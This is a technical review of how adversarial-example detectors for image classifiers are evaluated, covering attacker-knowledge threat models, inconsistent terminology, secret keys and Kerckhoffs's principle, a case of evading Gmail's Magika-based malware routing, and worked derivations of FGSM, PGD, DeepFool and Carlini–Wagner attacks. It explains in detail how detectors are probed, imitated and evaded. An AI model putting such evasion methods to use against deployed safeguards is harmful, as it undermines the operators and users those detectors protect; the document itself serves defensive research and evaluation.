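# Testing Adversarial-Example Detectors Against Attackers Who Know the Classifier but Not the Detector

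## The classifier, the detector and what the attacker knows

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. In a typical case from *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a standard classifier labels a photograph as a robin with 98.23% confidence. After a change of at most 4/255 of the brightness range at each pixel, too small for a person to see, it assigns the photograph to the wrong class.

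Researchers first tried to build classifiers that would label adversarial examples correctly. That proved difficult, and by 2017 several groups had turned to the more modest aim of detecting when somebody has tampered with an input, even if the classifier still gets it wrong. The component added to do this is called a *detector*. How well it works depends heavily on what the attacker knows. In a common test, the attacker has the classifier's parameters (the learned numbers that fix its behaviour) but knows nothing about the detector, on the assumption that the detector is much harder to obtain.

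### The base classifier and the altered image

The *base classifier*, f, is the protected model. For an image x, its last layer computes a number called a *logit*, Z(x)ᵢ, for each class i. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier's answer, C(x), is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit.

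*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) starts from a natural, unmodified image x to which the classifier C assigns the label l. An image x′ is an adversarial example if it is close to x and C(x′) ≠ l. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a class t in advance and needs C(x′) = t. Some attacks continue after the label changes, until the wrong class's logit exceeds every other logit by a set *confidence margin*, κ. With κ = 0, the classifier only just misclassifies the image.

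Two norms of the pixel-by-pixel change δ = x′ − x measure how close x′ is to x. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(Σδᵢ²), and the L∞ (L-infinity) norm is the largest change to any single pixel, max|δᵢ|. They can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. For example, an image from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, shifting every pixel by 0.1 gives an L∞ norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 2.8. Turning one pixel from black to white gives 1 under both norms, which makes it the larger change by L∞ but the smaller by L2.

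A *perturbation budget*, ε, limits the size of the change in the tester's chosen norm, so the attack must keep ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. To interpret a budget of 0.3, a reader needs to know the norm and the brightness scale. Other attacks have no fixed budget and search for the smallest change that works. Carlini and Wagner measured robustness this way, as the L2 distance to the nearest adversarial example. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, class such norms as approximations of human perception, which has no settled mathematical description.

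### The detector and its scores

A detector D computes a score for each input, flags the input as adversarial if the score is above a threshold, and accepts it otherwise. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) built their detector as a small network that branches off from one of the classifier's layers and estimates the probability that the input is adversarial. They trained the classifier first, froze its weights, then trained the detector on clean images and their altered copies. Freezing the weights makes testing easier because an attack computed from the classifier's parameters alone comes out the same with or without the detector.

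Some designs use a single network as both classifier and detector. Grosse and colleagues retrained the whole classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples, a scheme that Carlini and Wagner re-implemented. An attacker who doesn't know about the scheme computes the attack on the original network, so the attack does harm only if it *transfers*, meaning that it also works on the retrained network now in use.

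The response to a flag depends on the application. Metzen and colleagues had semi-autonomous systems in mind, where a flag could switch off autonomous operation and call in a human, with a warning that someone might be manipulating the system. *DAFAR* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2021) discards flagged inputs. Its detector rebuilds each image from the classifier's internal features and flags the image if the rebuilt version differs too much from the original. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, point out that a classifier can also output "don't know" when its prediction is uncertain, and they call rejection essential for authentication, such as controlling entry to a building. In each of these settings, the attacker needs f to misclassify x′ and D to accept it. The *joint evasion rate* is the share of attack attempts that achieve both.

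The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of adversarial examples that the detector flags. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Each false positive denies a legitimate user an answer or takes up a reviewer's time. Suppose a detector gives three adversarial images scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three clean images scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.55, it flags two of the adversarial images and none of the clean ones. With a threshold of 0.3, it flags all three adversarial images but also one of the clean ones.

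The *ROC curve* (short for "receiver operating characteristic") plots the TPR against the FPR for every possible threshold. The area under it, the *AUROC*, equals the probability that a random adversarial example gets a higher score than a random clean input. The six images above form nine pairs of one adversarial and one clean image, and the adversarial image scores higher in eight of them, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC doesn't depend on a choice of threshold, so two detectors with the same AUROC can behave quite differently at the threshold an operator sets.

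### Three levels of knowledge

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors against three types of attacker, following a scheme from Biggio and colleagues. Their *zero-knowledge* adversary computes adversarial examples on the unprotected classifier, unaware that a detector is in place. The term is unrelated to zero-knowledge proofs in cryptography. A plainer name for this is a *detector-unaware attack*.

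The *limited-knowledge* adversary knows what kind of detector is in use and how it was trained, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. The attacker therefore trains a substitute the same way on a separate dataset of similar size and quality, computes an attack that beats the substitute, and hopes the attack transfers to the real detector. When the classifier and detector are separate models, Carlini and Wagner let this attacker use the real classifier, because they want to measure what the detector adds.

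The *perfect-knowledge* adversary also has the detector's parameters and can search directly for an image that fools the classifier and passes the detector. This is a *detector-aware attack*. Metzen and colleagues tried one on their own detector and called the attacker "dynamic"; "adaptive" is also common. Carlini and Wagner found that the hard part is choosing the loss function, the quantity the search minimizes. An obvious choice often fails, which makes the detector look stronger than it is.

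Each of these attackers can do whatever a less informed one can, so a detector that misses detector-unaware attacks will also miss better informed ones. A detector that withstands an attacker who knows everything will also withstand one who knows less. Carlini and Wagner therefore regard the limited-knowledge test as interesting only for a detector that stops the unaware attacker but fails against the fully informed one.

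### Not knowing and suspecting

Two kinds of attacker know the classifier but not the detector. One doesn't know that a detector exists. The other suspects that there is one, as a competent attacker well might, but knows nothing about its type, training or parameters.

Definitions in the literature do not always distinguish between an attacker who lacks access to the detector and one who does not suspect that a detector exists. Metzen and colleagues define a "static" adversary as one with access to the classification network but not to the detector, without specifying whether the adversary suspects there is one. *RAID* (Eniser, Christakis and Wüstholz, 2020), a paper on a detector that reads the activity of selected neurons, also uses the term "static", but specifies that the adversary is unaware of any detection mechanism.

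An attacker who is unaware of the detector has no reason to do more than fool the classifier. One who suspects a detector may produce different images by taking general precautions, such as shrinking the change, confining it to a few pixels, or raising κ so that the classifier assigns the wrong class with high confidence. Which of these helps, if any, depends on the detector. Miller and colleagues point out that an attacker who faces an unknown detector cannot tell what level of confidence will get past it. They add that a stronger attack may be easier to detect.

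The attacker's precautions are guesses, and an experiment can easily make them better informed than they should be. A tester who tries ten values of κ and reports the one that evades the detector most often has chosen κ using the detector's responses, which an attacker who only suspects that a detector exists would not have.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum offer a finer scale. They separate knowledge of the defence from knowledge of the model, the data and the training procedure. For the defence, they distinguish full awareness (the defence and its parameters), partial awareness (the defence but not its parameters), and a list of potential defences, which an attacker might get from partial inside information. An attacker who merely suspects a defence ranks below all of these, because their list is so long that it rules out almost nothing. Fenaux and Kerschbaum gathered 83 recent papers on attacks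 against image classifiers and report that none used any information about a defence.

### One attacker, many names

The detector-unaware attacker has at least six names, including "static" and "zero-knowledge". *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) uses "oblivious" for an attacker who knows the model's parameters but is unaware of the defence. Miller and colleagues describe the attack as white-box with respect to the classifier and black-box with respect to the detector. Their wording is clumsy but hard to misread, and it also covers the suspicious attacker.

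Papers use "black-box" for attackers with different levels of knowledge. *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (Alam, Datta and colleagues, 2022) uses it for the zero-knowledge attacker, although this attacker computes the attack on the unprotected model itself. Carlini and Wagner had used it for their limited-knowledge attacker, who knows more. Elsewhere it usually describes an attacker who cannot see inside the classifier at all.

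"Gray-box" is worse. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Online Alternate Generator against Adversarial Attacks*, remark that it has more than one definition and set out three:

- Taran and colleagues' attacker knows the classifier's architecture, its data and its output labels, but neither its parameters nor the defence.
- Zheng and Hong's attacker knows the classifier's architecture and the defence strategy, but the parameters of neither.
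- The attacker whom Li and colleagues themselves adopt has the classifier's architecture and parameters and is unaware of the defence, which makes this the detector-unaware attacker again.

Two later definitions of a gray-box attacker don't mention a detector. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, a 2021 review by Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, defines the attacker as someone who has the training data but doesn't know the classifier's architecture. Under Guo and colleagues' definition, the attacker may know the architecture but not the parameters, or have similar training data but not the exact weights.

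Papers can use "gray-box" for attackers who know different things. MagNet, a defence that Meng and Chen published in 2017, combines detectors with a component that moves accepted inputs back towards normal images, and *MagNet* (2017) reports that it is effective in "graybox scenarios". Carlini and Wagner attacked it later that year in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017). They describe MagNet's gray-box attacker as having the classifier's parameters, knowing that MagNet protects it, and lacking only the defence's parameters. Liu and colleagues also mainly designed and tested DAFAR against a "gray-box adversary", but theirs does not know that any defence is in place. "Effective against gray-box attacks" is therefore a stronger claim for MagNet, where it means resistance to a limited-knowledge attacker, than for DAFAR, where it means resistance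 to a detector-unaware attacker.

The history of these terms is also muddled. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) credits the gray-box scenario to Meng and Chen, yet defines it as access to the classifier and no information about the defence. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) distinguishes a "gray-box" attacker, who knows the defence technique but not its exact parameters, from an "oblivious" one, who is completely unaware of it. But it then glosses "oblivious" as "black-box".

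*Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021), a survey from a neighbouring field, describes gray-box attacks as a wide spectrum and asks authors to state what the attacker does and does not know. Aldahdooh and colleagues grade knowledge of the classifier and knowledge of the detector on two separate scales, which removes most of the ambiguity. The names fall on those two scales as follows.

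| Name | Source | Classifier's parameters | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Metzen and colleagues | Known | No access; awareness left open |
| Static | Eniser and colleagues | Known | Unaware of it |
| Zero-knowledge | Carlini and Wagner | Known | Unaware of it |
| Oblivious | *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* | Known | Unaware of it |
| Black-box | Alam and colleagues | Known | Unaware of it |
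| White-box for the classifier, black-box for the detector | Miller and colleagues | Known | Unknown; the attacker may suspect one |
| Gray-box | Liu and colleagues | Known | Unaware of it |
| Gray-box | *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* | Known | Aware of it, without its parameters |
| Black-box | Carlini and Wagner | Known, if the detector is a separate model | Type and training known, parameters not |
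| Gray-box | Aldahdooh and colleagues | Unknown; training data known | Graded separately |

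## Why the attacker is assumed to know the classifier but not the detector

Researchers defend this assumption on two grounds. Some argue that it is realistic, because an attacker can often get the classifier but not the detector. Others care less about realism and run the test because it takes few resources and shows what a detector adds to an unprotected classifier. The test may therefore be useful even if the assumption is unrealistic.

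### Getting hold of the classifier

If a classifier's parameters are public, an attacker can download them. If they are private, Miller and colleagues argue, the attacker can still build a good approximation. The best type of classifier for a task is often common knowledge, so someone with good labelled data can train a *surrogate*, a stand-in for the real classifier, and compute the attack on that. Someone who knows less can send the real classifier many inputs and train the surrogate on its outputs. Miller and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Attacks computed on the surrogate fooled the real classifier over 80% of the time when any wrong class would do, and 56% when the attacker needed a particular one.

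Operators can watch for suspicious queries, though. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner keep a history of each user's queries and flag the account when too many look alike. They tested two standard attacks that build an adversarial example by repeatedly querying the classifier for labels. Both always succeeded, but one triggered 288 detections on average and the other 6,377. If every detection closes an account, the attacker needs that many accounts to produce one adversarial example. The scheme cannot catch an attacker who trains a surrogate on their own data and sends no queries.

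So the assumption that the attacker has the real parameters is accurate for a public classifier but somewhat overstates what the attacker knows about a private one.

### The case for a hidden detector

Metzen and colleagues pointed out in a 2017 footnote that an operator often has to show the classifier's predictions to a user, who may be an attacker, but typically uses the detector's output only internally. In 2019, Miller and colleagues gave a full argument for assuming that the attacker is unaware of the detector.

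Miller and colleagues think that in a security-sensitive setting, where the defence is not common knowledge, it would take a well-placed insider to know the detector completely, including its threshold. They consider it unreasonable to expect a detector to defeat insiders. Organizations have other measures for that, such as limiting who knows what and monitoring staff with sensitive access. Miller and colleagues want any test against a fully informed attacker to include those measures too.

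But an attacker doesn't need an insider if the detector is public. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen defences, some of them detectors, and found that the code for every one was public or available on request. An operator who installs a published detector with its published parameters has no secret to protect. The insider argument therefore applies only to detectors that the operator has designed, or at least retrained, in private, and a single leak could expose even those.

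Miller and colleagues also point out that there are many possible detectors and no accepted standard, so the attacker doesn't know which one to prepare for. Classifiers differ from detectors in this respect. The attacker's uncertainty protects the operator more when a single flagged attempt leads to a closed account or an investigation. If failed attempts have no consequences, the attacker can prepare an image for each well-known detector and submit them in turn.

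The assumption depends largely on whether the attacker can query the detector. Miller and colleagues say there may be no natural way to do so, but that depends on what the system does when it flags an image. If it returns "don't know", the attacker learns which side of the threshold each image fell on. Miller and colleagues concede this in a footnote and advise against returning "don't know" when the attacker might receive the classifier's decision.

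Their advice is hard to follow in authentication, where they call rejection essential, because the attacker can see whether the door opens. A door may stay shut because the classifier did not recognize the face, but this attacker has the classifier's parameters and can compute its output without querying the system. If the classifier would have opened the door, something else must have kept it shut. Knowing more about the classifier therefore lets the attacker learn more about the detector from a visible response. When the attacker can observe the result, the same problem affects DAFAR, which discards flagged inputs, and Metzen and colleagues' proposal to hand control to a human.

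A detector's yes-or-no answers can be enough for an attacker to build a substitute for it. *VectorSmuggle* (2026), a paper about hiding stolen data in the numerical vectors that AI systems use to index documents, describes the standard method, in which the attacker queries the deployed detector often enough to train the substitute and then transfers attacks from it to the real detector. Miller and colleagues objected in 2019 that nobody had shown that attacks transfer well from substitute detectors, although Carlini and Wagner had reported successful attacks of this kind in 2017.

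An operator can make it harder for the attacker to tell when the detector has flagged an input. Chen and colleagues suggest banning a user a random number of queries after a detection, so that the attacker cannot tell which query triggered it, but the attacker keeps receiving answers until the ban. An operator could instead return the classifier's normal output and log the flag for later review. This hides the detector well, but it helps only if the operator can still prevent or reverse the harm at review, as might be possible with a suspicious payment but not with a door that has already been opened.

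Miller and colleagues' last argument is about fairness. They describe the fully informed test as highly lopsided, because the attacker knows everything about the defence while the defender, who built the detector in advance, knows nothing about the attacker. Near-perfect detection with few false alarms may be theoretically impossible under those conditions, and they prefer the detector-unaware attack partly because it is "far less asymmetric". Fairness is a weak reason to choose a security test, since real attackers don't have to be fair. But the argument is a reason not to treat the fully informed test as a simple pass or fail, because a detector that makes attacks harder work may be worth having even if a determined attacker can beat it.

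### Secret designs and secret keys

The broadest objection to relying on a hidden detector is *Kerckhoffs's principle*, which holds that a system should remain secure even if everything about it except the value of a key becomes public. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued for this in 1883, writing about military communication. Engineers call the opposite approach "security through obscurity". Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, apply the principle to adversarial examples. They consider it unreasonable to assume that a defender can keep the defence algorithm secret, even when the attacker cannot see inside the classifier.

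Miller and colleagues make a claim about what attackers are likely to know, while Kerckhoffs gave advice about what a designer should rely on, so the two conflict less directly than they may seem to. His advice holds even if most attackers don't know how the system works. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), which applies the principle to AI, grants that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack, since the attacker first has to find out how it works. A hidden detector may well stop attacks for a while, but the operator is in trouble when the secret gets out and there is nothing to replace it with.

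Carlini and colleagues accept that a defender may keep a small amount of information secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. They give the example of a defence that adds the same random vector to every output of the classifier. An attacker who knows the original output can extract the secret vector by subtracting that output from what the system returns.

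A detector's parameters sit awkwardly between a design and a key. The operator can replace them by training the detector again. But if an attack on one trained copy also works on the next, retraining restores little security, and if the attacker can see the detector's decisions, its parameters are open to imitation. The conditions favour a secret made for the purpose, and several groups have proposed one:

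- Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, assume that the attacker knows the design of both the classifier and the defence. Only the key to one block of the system is secret.
- In *Detecting Adversarial Examples via Key-based Network* (2018), the network computes a code for each input, and the detector flags the input if the code doesn't closely match the signature of any class. The algorithm is public, and the secret keys pick out one of an exponential number of possible versions.
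- *The Taboo Trap* (2018) describes a detector that monitors the activity of a chosen set of neurons. The key determines which neurons and which ranges of activity count. A vendor could sell one version to consumers and another to industry, so that attacks developed on the consumer product would fail on the industrial one.

Keys have limits that their proponents acknowledge. *Sitatapatra* (2019), which builds keys into the classifier itself, concedes that an attacker with access to a protected system can observe its inputs and outputs and construct adversarial examples by standard methods. The key only stops those examples from working on systems with a different key. The paper adds that it is impractical to give each unit of a product that sells for a few dollars its own key. Units that share a key presumably also share weaknesses, so an attacker can buy one and use it to develop attacks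 on the others.

Miller and colleagues propose instead that the operator install several detectors and pick one at random for each input, perhaps using the computer's clock, so that even an insider cannot predict the choice. The attacker can respond by submitting many variants, which takes more work. Tramèr and colleagues describe another response, *Expectation over Transformation*, in which the attacker computes the best change to the image under many random draws and averages the results. An attacker who knows which detectors are installed could use this method to look for an image that passes most of them.

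If the operator relies on a key, the test should use a limited-knowledge attack, in which the attacker knows the detector's design but not the key. A detector-unaware attack would overstate the detector's robustness, because the attacker would not know a design that the detector's makers have published.

### A public classifier in Gmail's malware filter

Gmail's malware filter is a working system against which these assumptions can be checked. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes how the filter handles an attachment. It first runs a quick check for the signatures of known malware. If it finds none, a neural network called Magika helps identify the file type and route the file to a specialized scanner, such as one for PDFs. Google had released Magika as open-source software, and when the researchers disclosed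 their attack, the version in Gmail had exactly the same parameters.

Nasr and colleagues computed an attack on Magika alone. By changing 13 bytes of a malicious file, they made Magika misidentify the file's type in 90% of cases, which sends the file to a scanner built for a different type. Working with Gmail researchers, they also produced malware that evaded the entire pipeline.

The assumption that the attacker knows the classifier holds completely for Gmail. Keeping the scanners private didn't help much, because a misrouted file never reached the scanner most likely to catch it. The assumption that the attacker cannot query the system fails, since anyone can email a file to their own account and check the result. The researchers sent samples through Gmail to check that it behaved like the public version of Magika. The comparison is limited because Gmail's scanners look for malware, not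 adversarial examples.

Google has since deployed a defence. Nasr and colleagues report that a well-resourced attacker now has to change 50 bytes to succeed just 20% of the time. They evaluated possible defences on the assumption that the defender may keep a small set of secrets, as in cryptography. This assumption is closer to Kerckhoffs's principle than to relying on a hidden design.

They also question more generally whether such an attacker is realistic. Very few real attackers are known to have used gradients (calculations of how each part of the input affects the model's output) to harm a production system, usually because easier methods exist. Someone who goes to that much trouble seems likely to consider other defences. However, toolkits such as CleverHans and Foolbox include ready-made standard attacks, so a fairly casual attacker could run one without knowing that a detector exists.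 *VectorSmuggle* similarly describes its own simple detectors as a deterrent against casual attackers, not a security control to depend on.

### Reasons that don't depend on realism

Testing with an attacker who knows the classifier but not the detector isolates the detector's effect. Suppose a tester collects 1,000 altered images that all fool the unprotected classifier, and the detector flags 850 of them. The attacker's success rate falls from 100% to 15%, entirely because of the detector. If the attacker also had to guess at the classifier, some images would fail even without the detector. The detector's effect is harder to isolate when a single network acts as both classifier and detector. In their limited-knowledge test, Carlini and Wagner handle this by comparing attacks made without access to the unprotected classifier with attacks made without access to the combined network.

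The test also takes little work, because a tester can compute the attack images once and use them on any number of detectors. A detector-aware attack takes new work for each detector. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate such attacks, because each one needs tuning to the specific defence.

In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) adapt an existing detector to a new classifier. During training they compute attacks from the classifier alone, and after each pass through the training data they use another classifier-only attack to choose which version of the detector to keep. They use four detector-aware attacks only in the final evaluation. This division is sensible, although the version that best detects classifier-only attacks may not be the one that best withstands detector-aware attacks.

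Testing every detector on the same images also makes comparisons cleaner. *Learning to Verify* (2026) instead optimizes a separate attack against each detector's score, with the threshold set to reject 5% of clean inputs. This is closer to what an informed attacker would do, but a detector can then rank higher because its attack was badly tuned. Shared images avoid this problem, but the resulting ranking applies to an attacker who ignores all the detectors, and it may change once attackers adapt to each one.

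Finally, the test serves as a first check that a detector must pass. Carlini and Wagner used it this way and found that six of the ten detectors they tested were significantly less effective than previously believed.

Carlini and colleagues nevertheless wrote in 2019 that there is "no justification" for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. They call resistance to such an attacker a bare minimum that in no way suggests a defence will withstand further attacks. They add that Carlini and Wagner had included this attacker only to show that some defences failed even against a very weak opponent. The two regret not making this explicit and discourage others from citing their paper to support the assumption.

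Chen and colleagues, including both Carlini and Wagner, do not apply this literally. They begin their own evaluation with unmodified attacks and describe the result as a useful first step that is not sufficient. The dispute is over what a researcher may claim after a detector has passed. The methodological arguments justify running the test but give no reason to call the detector secure.

### From the main test to one of several

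For some years many researchers tested detectors only against attackers who knew the classifier but not the detector. According to Tramèr and colleagues, researchers evaluated almost none of their own defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. These figures come from successive surveys and cover defences in general, including classifiers built to resist attack, so they give only a rough idea of the trend for detectors. Metzen and colleagues were an early exception, as they tested against a "dynamic" attacker in 2017.

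Adaptive testing became more common, but the tests were not always good. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences they examined, even though the original authors had already tested almost all of them against adaptive attacks. Some of those authors had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

Several papers from 2026 include a detector-aware attack as standard. Vashagh and Razavi-Far state that researchers must also evaluate detectors against such attacks. *USAD* (2026), which presents a detector based on statistical tests, gives the attacker full access to both the classifier and the detector. The attacker searches within an L∞ budget for changes that raise the classifier's error while lowering the detector's statistic. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same practice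 to models that process images and text together. It reports detection results for attacks of the type used in training and for unseen attacks, and separately evaluates the detector against an attacker who knows it.

*VectorSmuggle* shows why the extra test is worth running. One of its detectors perfectly separated random noise of a given size from clean data (AUROC 1). When an informed attacker made changes of the same size, the AUROC fell to 0, meaning the altered vectors consistently looked more normal than the clean ones.

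Researchers still report scores from attacks that ignore the detector in fields where nobody is trying to evade it. *Shapes are not enough* (2026) uses adversarial examples to find weaknesses in particle-physics models that classify collision events. It trains a detector in each of ten independent runs and tests it on attacks generated in the other runs. After the detector removes the events it flags, about 5% to 8% of attacks still fool the classifier. A physicist has less reason than an email provider to worry about an opponent who studies the detector. Carlini and colleagues would still ask for an adaptive attack, because they think that finding out how badly a model can fail requires testing the worst case, even if nobody is trying to cause it.

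## How attacks on the classifier alone are made

To train a classifier, engineers compute how its *loss*, a measure of its error on a labelled image, changes with each parameter, and adjust the parameters to reduce it. An attacker can instead keep the parameters fixed and compute how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. These rates, one per pixel, make up the *gradient* of the loss with respect to the image, ∇L. Anyone with f's parameters can compute all of them in one forward and one backward pass through the network. The usual loss is *cross-entropy*, −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct class.

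Some attacks raise the classifier's loss as far as they can within a perturbation budget, which tends to leave the image deep inside the wrong class. Others look for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, which leaves the image just across the decision boundary. Anyone testing a detector needs to know which kind they are using.

An attack on a classifier with two inputs can be worked out by hand. Suppose the classifier computes the score s(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ and answers A when s is positive and B when s is negative. The inputs are plain numbers rather than pixels, so they can be negative. The attacker starts at x = (1, 0.5), where s = 5, and wants the answer B. The gradient of s is (3, 4) everywhere and has an L2 length of 5, so moving directly against it lowers s by 5 for each unit of distance.

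### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest of these attacks, the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM). It makes one change to the image:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Here y is the correct label, and the sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. Every pixel with a nonzero gradient therefore moves by exactly ε in whichever direction raises the loss. For a targeted attack, the attacker instead computes the loss for the target class t and subtracts the step.

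If the classifier is linear, no other change within the same L∞ budget does more damage than the gradient-sign step. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the step to work on them too. They also used linearity to explain why such small changes are enough. In a linear score with n pixels as inputs and weights of average size m, the step shifts the score by εmn. This shift grows with the number of pixels, although no single pixel changes by more than ε.

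The user of FGSM sets only ε, and the attack ends after one step, whether or not the label has changed. In the two-input example, the step lowers s by 7ε, so ε = 0.5 leaves s at 1.5 and the attack fails, while ε = 1 takes s to −2 and the attack succeeds. Any ε above 5/7 (about 0.71) would work, but FGSM doesn't search for the smallest one that does.

FGSM can make a classifier choose the wrong class with high confidence. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reproduces the best-known case, in which a change of 0.007 per pixel switches the prediction from panda (57.7% confidence) to gibbon (99.3%). On MNIST with ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues fooled one network on 89.4% of images, and its average confidence in its predictions was 97.6%. A larger ε doesn't always raise the success rate, because the gradient at x is a poor guide to the loss far from x.

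### Many steps: projected gradient descent

The obvious remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin and colleagues did this in the *basic iterative method*. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started from a random point within the budget, and their version, *projected gradient descent* (PGD), became the standard attack. Each step is

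x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign(∇L(x⁽ᵏ⁾, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π is a projection that brings the image back within the budget. Under the L∞ norm the projection is easy: any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value goes back to the limit.

Users of the PGD function in *Torchattacks* (2020), a software library of ready-made attacks, set ε, α, the number of steps and whether to start at random. A tester can also repeat the attack from several random starts and keep the best result. PGD runs for the full number of steps, even if the label changes early. In the two-input example with ε = 1 and α = 0.25, starting from x itself, s goes from 5 to 3.25, 1.5, −0.25 and −2. The label changes to B at the third step, the fourth uses up the budget, and the projection cancels every step after that. PGD therefore tends to use the whole budget and to push the image as far into the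 wrong class as that allows.

For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01. For CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, they used ε = 8/255 with 7 steps of 2/255, and 20 steps for their hardest test. *Learning to Verify* later trained its CIFAR-10 detector with the same ε, step size and seven steps, but used 80 steps for evaluation.

Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The attack ended at many different points, but the final losses were nearly the same. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. Later work on AutoAttack showed that this was too optimistic.

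### The nearest boundary: DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, looked for the smallest L2 change that alters the label. A linear score with weights w has an exact answer:

r = −s(x) · w / ‖w‖²

In the example, w = (3, 4) and ‖w‖² = 25, so r = (−0.6, −0.8). The attacker moves the input a distance of 1 to (0.4, −0.3), the nearest boundary point.

A network's decision boundary is curved, so DeepFool replaces the network with a linear approximation at the current image, moves to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats from there. With more than two classes, it estimates the distance to the boundary of every other class and moves toward the nearest one, so the attacker doesn't choose which wrong class the network assigns.

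DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, so the resulting image is barely misclassified. Since the steps often converge to a point exactly on the boundary, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the total change by 1 + η to cross it, with η = 0.02. In the example, the extra 2% moves the point to (0.388, −0.316), where s = −0.1. The user sets η and, in practice, a limit on the number of steps.

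On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's average change was 2.3% of the length of the image vector, against 12% for FGSM. On GoogLeNet, which sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, it was 0.19% against 4.7%. The comparison somewhat favours DeepFool, because it uses the L2 norm, for which FGSM was not designed, and gives FGSM the same ε for every image. But the gap is large enough to show that FGSM changes images far more than necessary. DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the smallest change either, because each step uses only the approximation at the current image.

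### Distance against confidence: the Carlini–Wagner attack

The attack that Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, designed for the L2 norm also seeks a small change, but it lets the attacker choose both the wrong class and how firmly the classifier assigns it. The attacker picks a target class t and minimizes

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

where ‖·‖ is the L2 norm and

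ℓ(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ )

The inner difference is the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the target. It is positive when another class leads and negative when the target leads. Once the target leads by the confidence margin κ, ℓ is at its minimum of −κ. After that, only the distance term can shrink, which pulls the image back towards the original. The ideal result is the closest image on which the target leads by κ. Carlini and Wagner call the result a *low-confidence* adversarial example if κ = 0 and a *high-confidence* one if κ is larger.

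The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. In the two-input example, the logits can be s for A and 0 for B, so ℓ = max(s, −κ). After a move of length d straight towards the boundary, s = 5 − 5d. With κ = 0, the attacker minimizes d² + c · max(5 − 5d, 0), and for small c the minimum is at d = 2.5c. If c = 0.2, the attacker stops halfway to the boundary, at s = 2.5, and the input is still classified as A. At c = 0.4, the attacker reaches the boundary point (0.4, −0.3). A larger c gives the same minimum, because past the boundary ℓ stays at 0 and only the distance grows. With κ = 5, ℓ keeps falling until s = −5. The attacker reaches that value at c = 0.8, at the point (−0.2, −1.1), a distance of 2 from the start.

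Nobody knows the right c for a real network in advance, so the attack finds it by *binary search*. It runs a full minimization with one value of c, tries a larger value if that fails and a smaller one if it succeeds, and repeats, narrowing the range each time. It keeps the best image found. If c is too large, the early steps change the label without limiting the distance, which makes the result worse. On an MNIST network, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. Above 1 it always succeeded, but with larger changes than necessary.

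Using logits instead of probabilities also makes the attack much stronger. With a loss based on probabilities, a value of c that worked near the boundary had no effect at the original image, because the gradient there was about a million times too small. When Carlini and Wagner put probabilities into the same formula, the attack's success rate on randomly chosen targets fell from 100% to 44%. Aldahdooh and colleagues define Z as the logits in their list of notation but call it the softmax function when they give this formula, and anyone who followed the second description would build the weaker attack.

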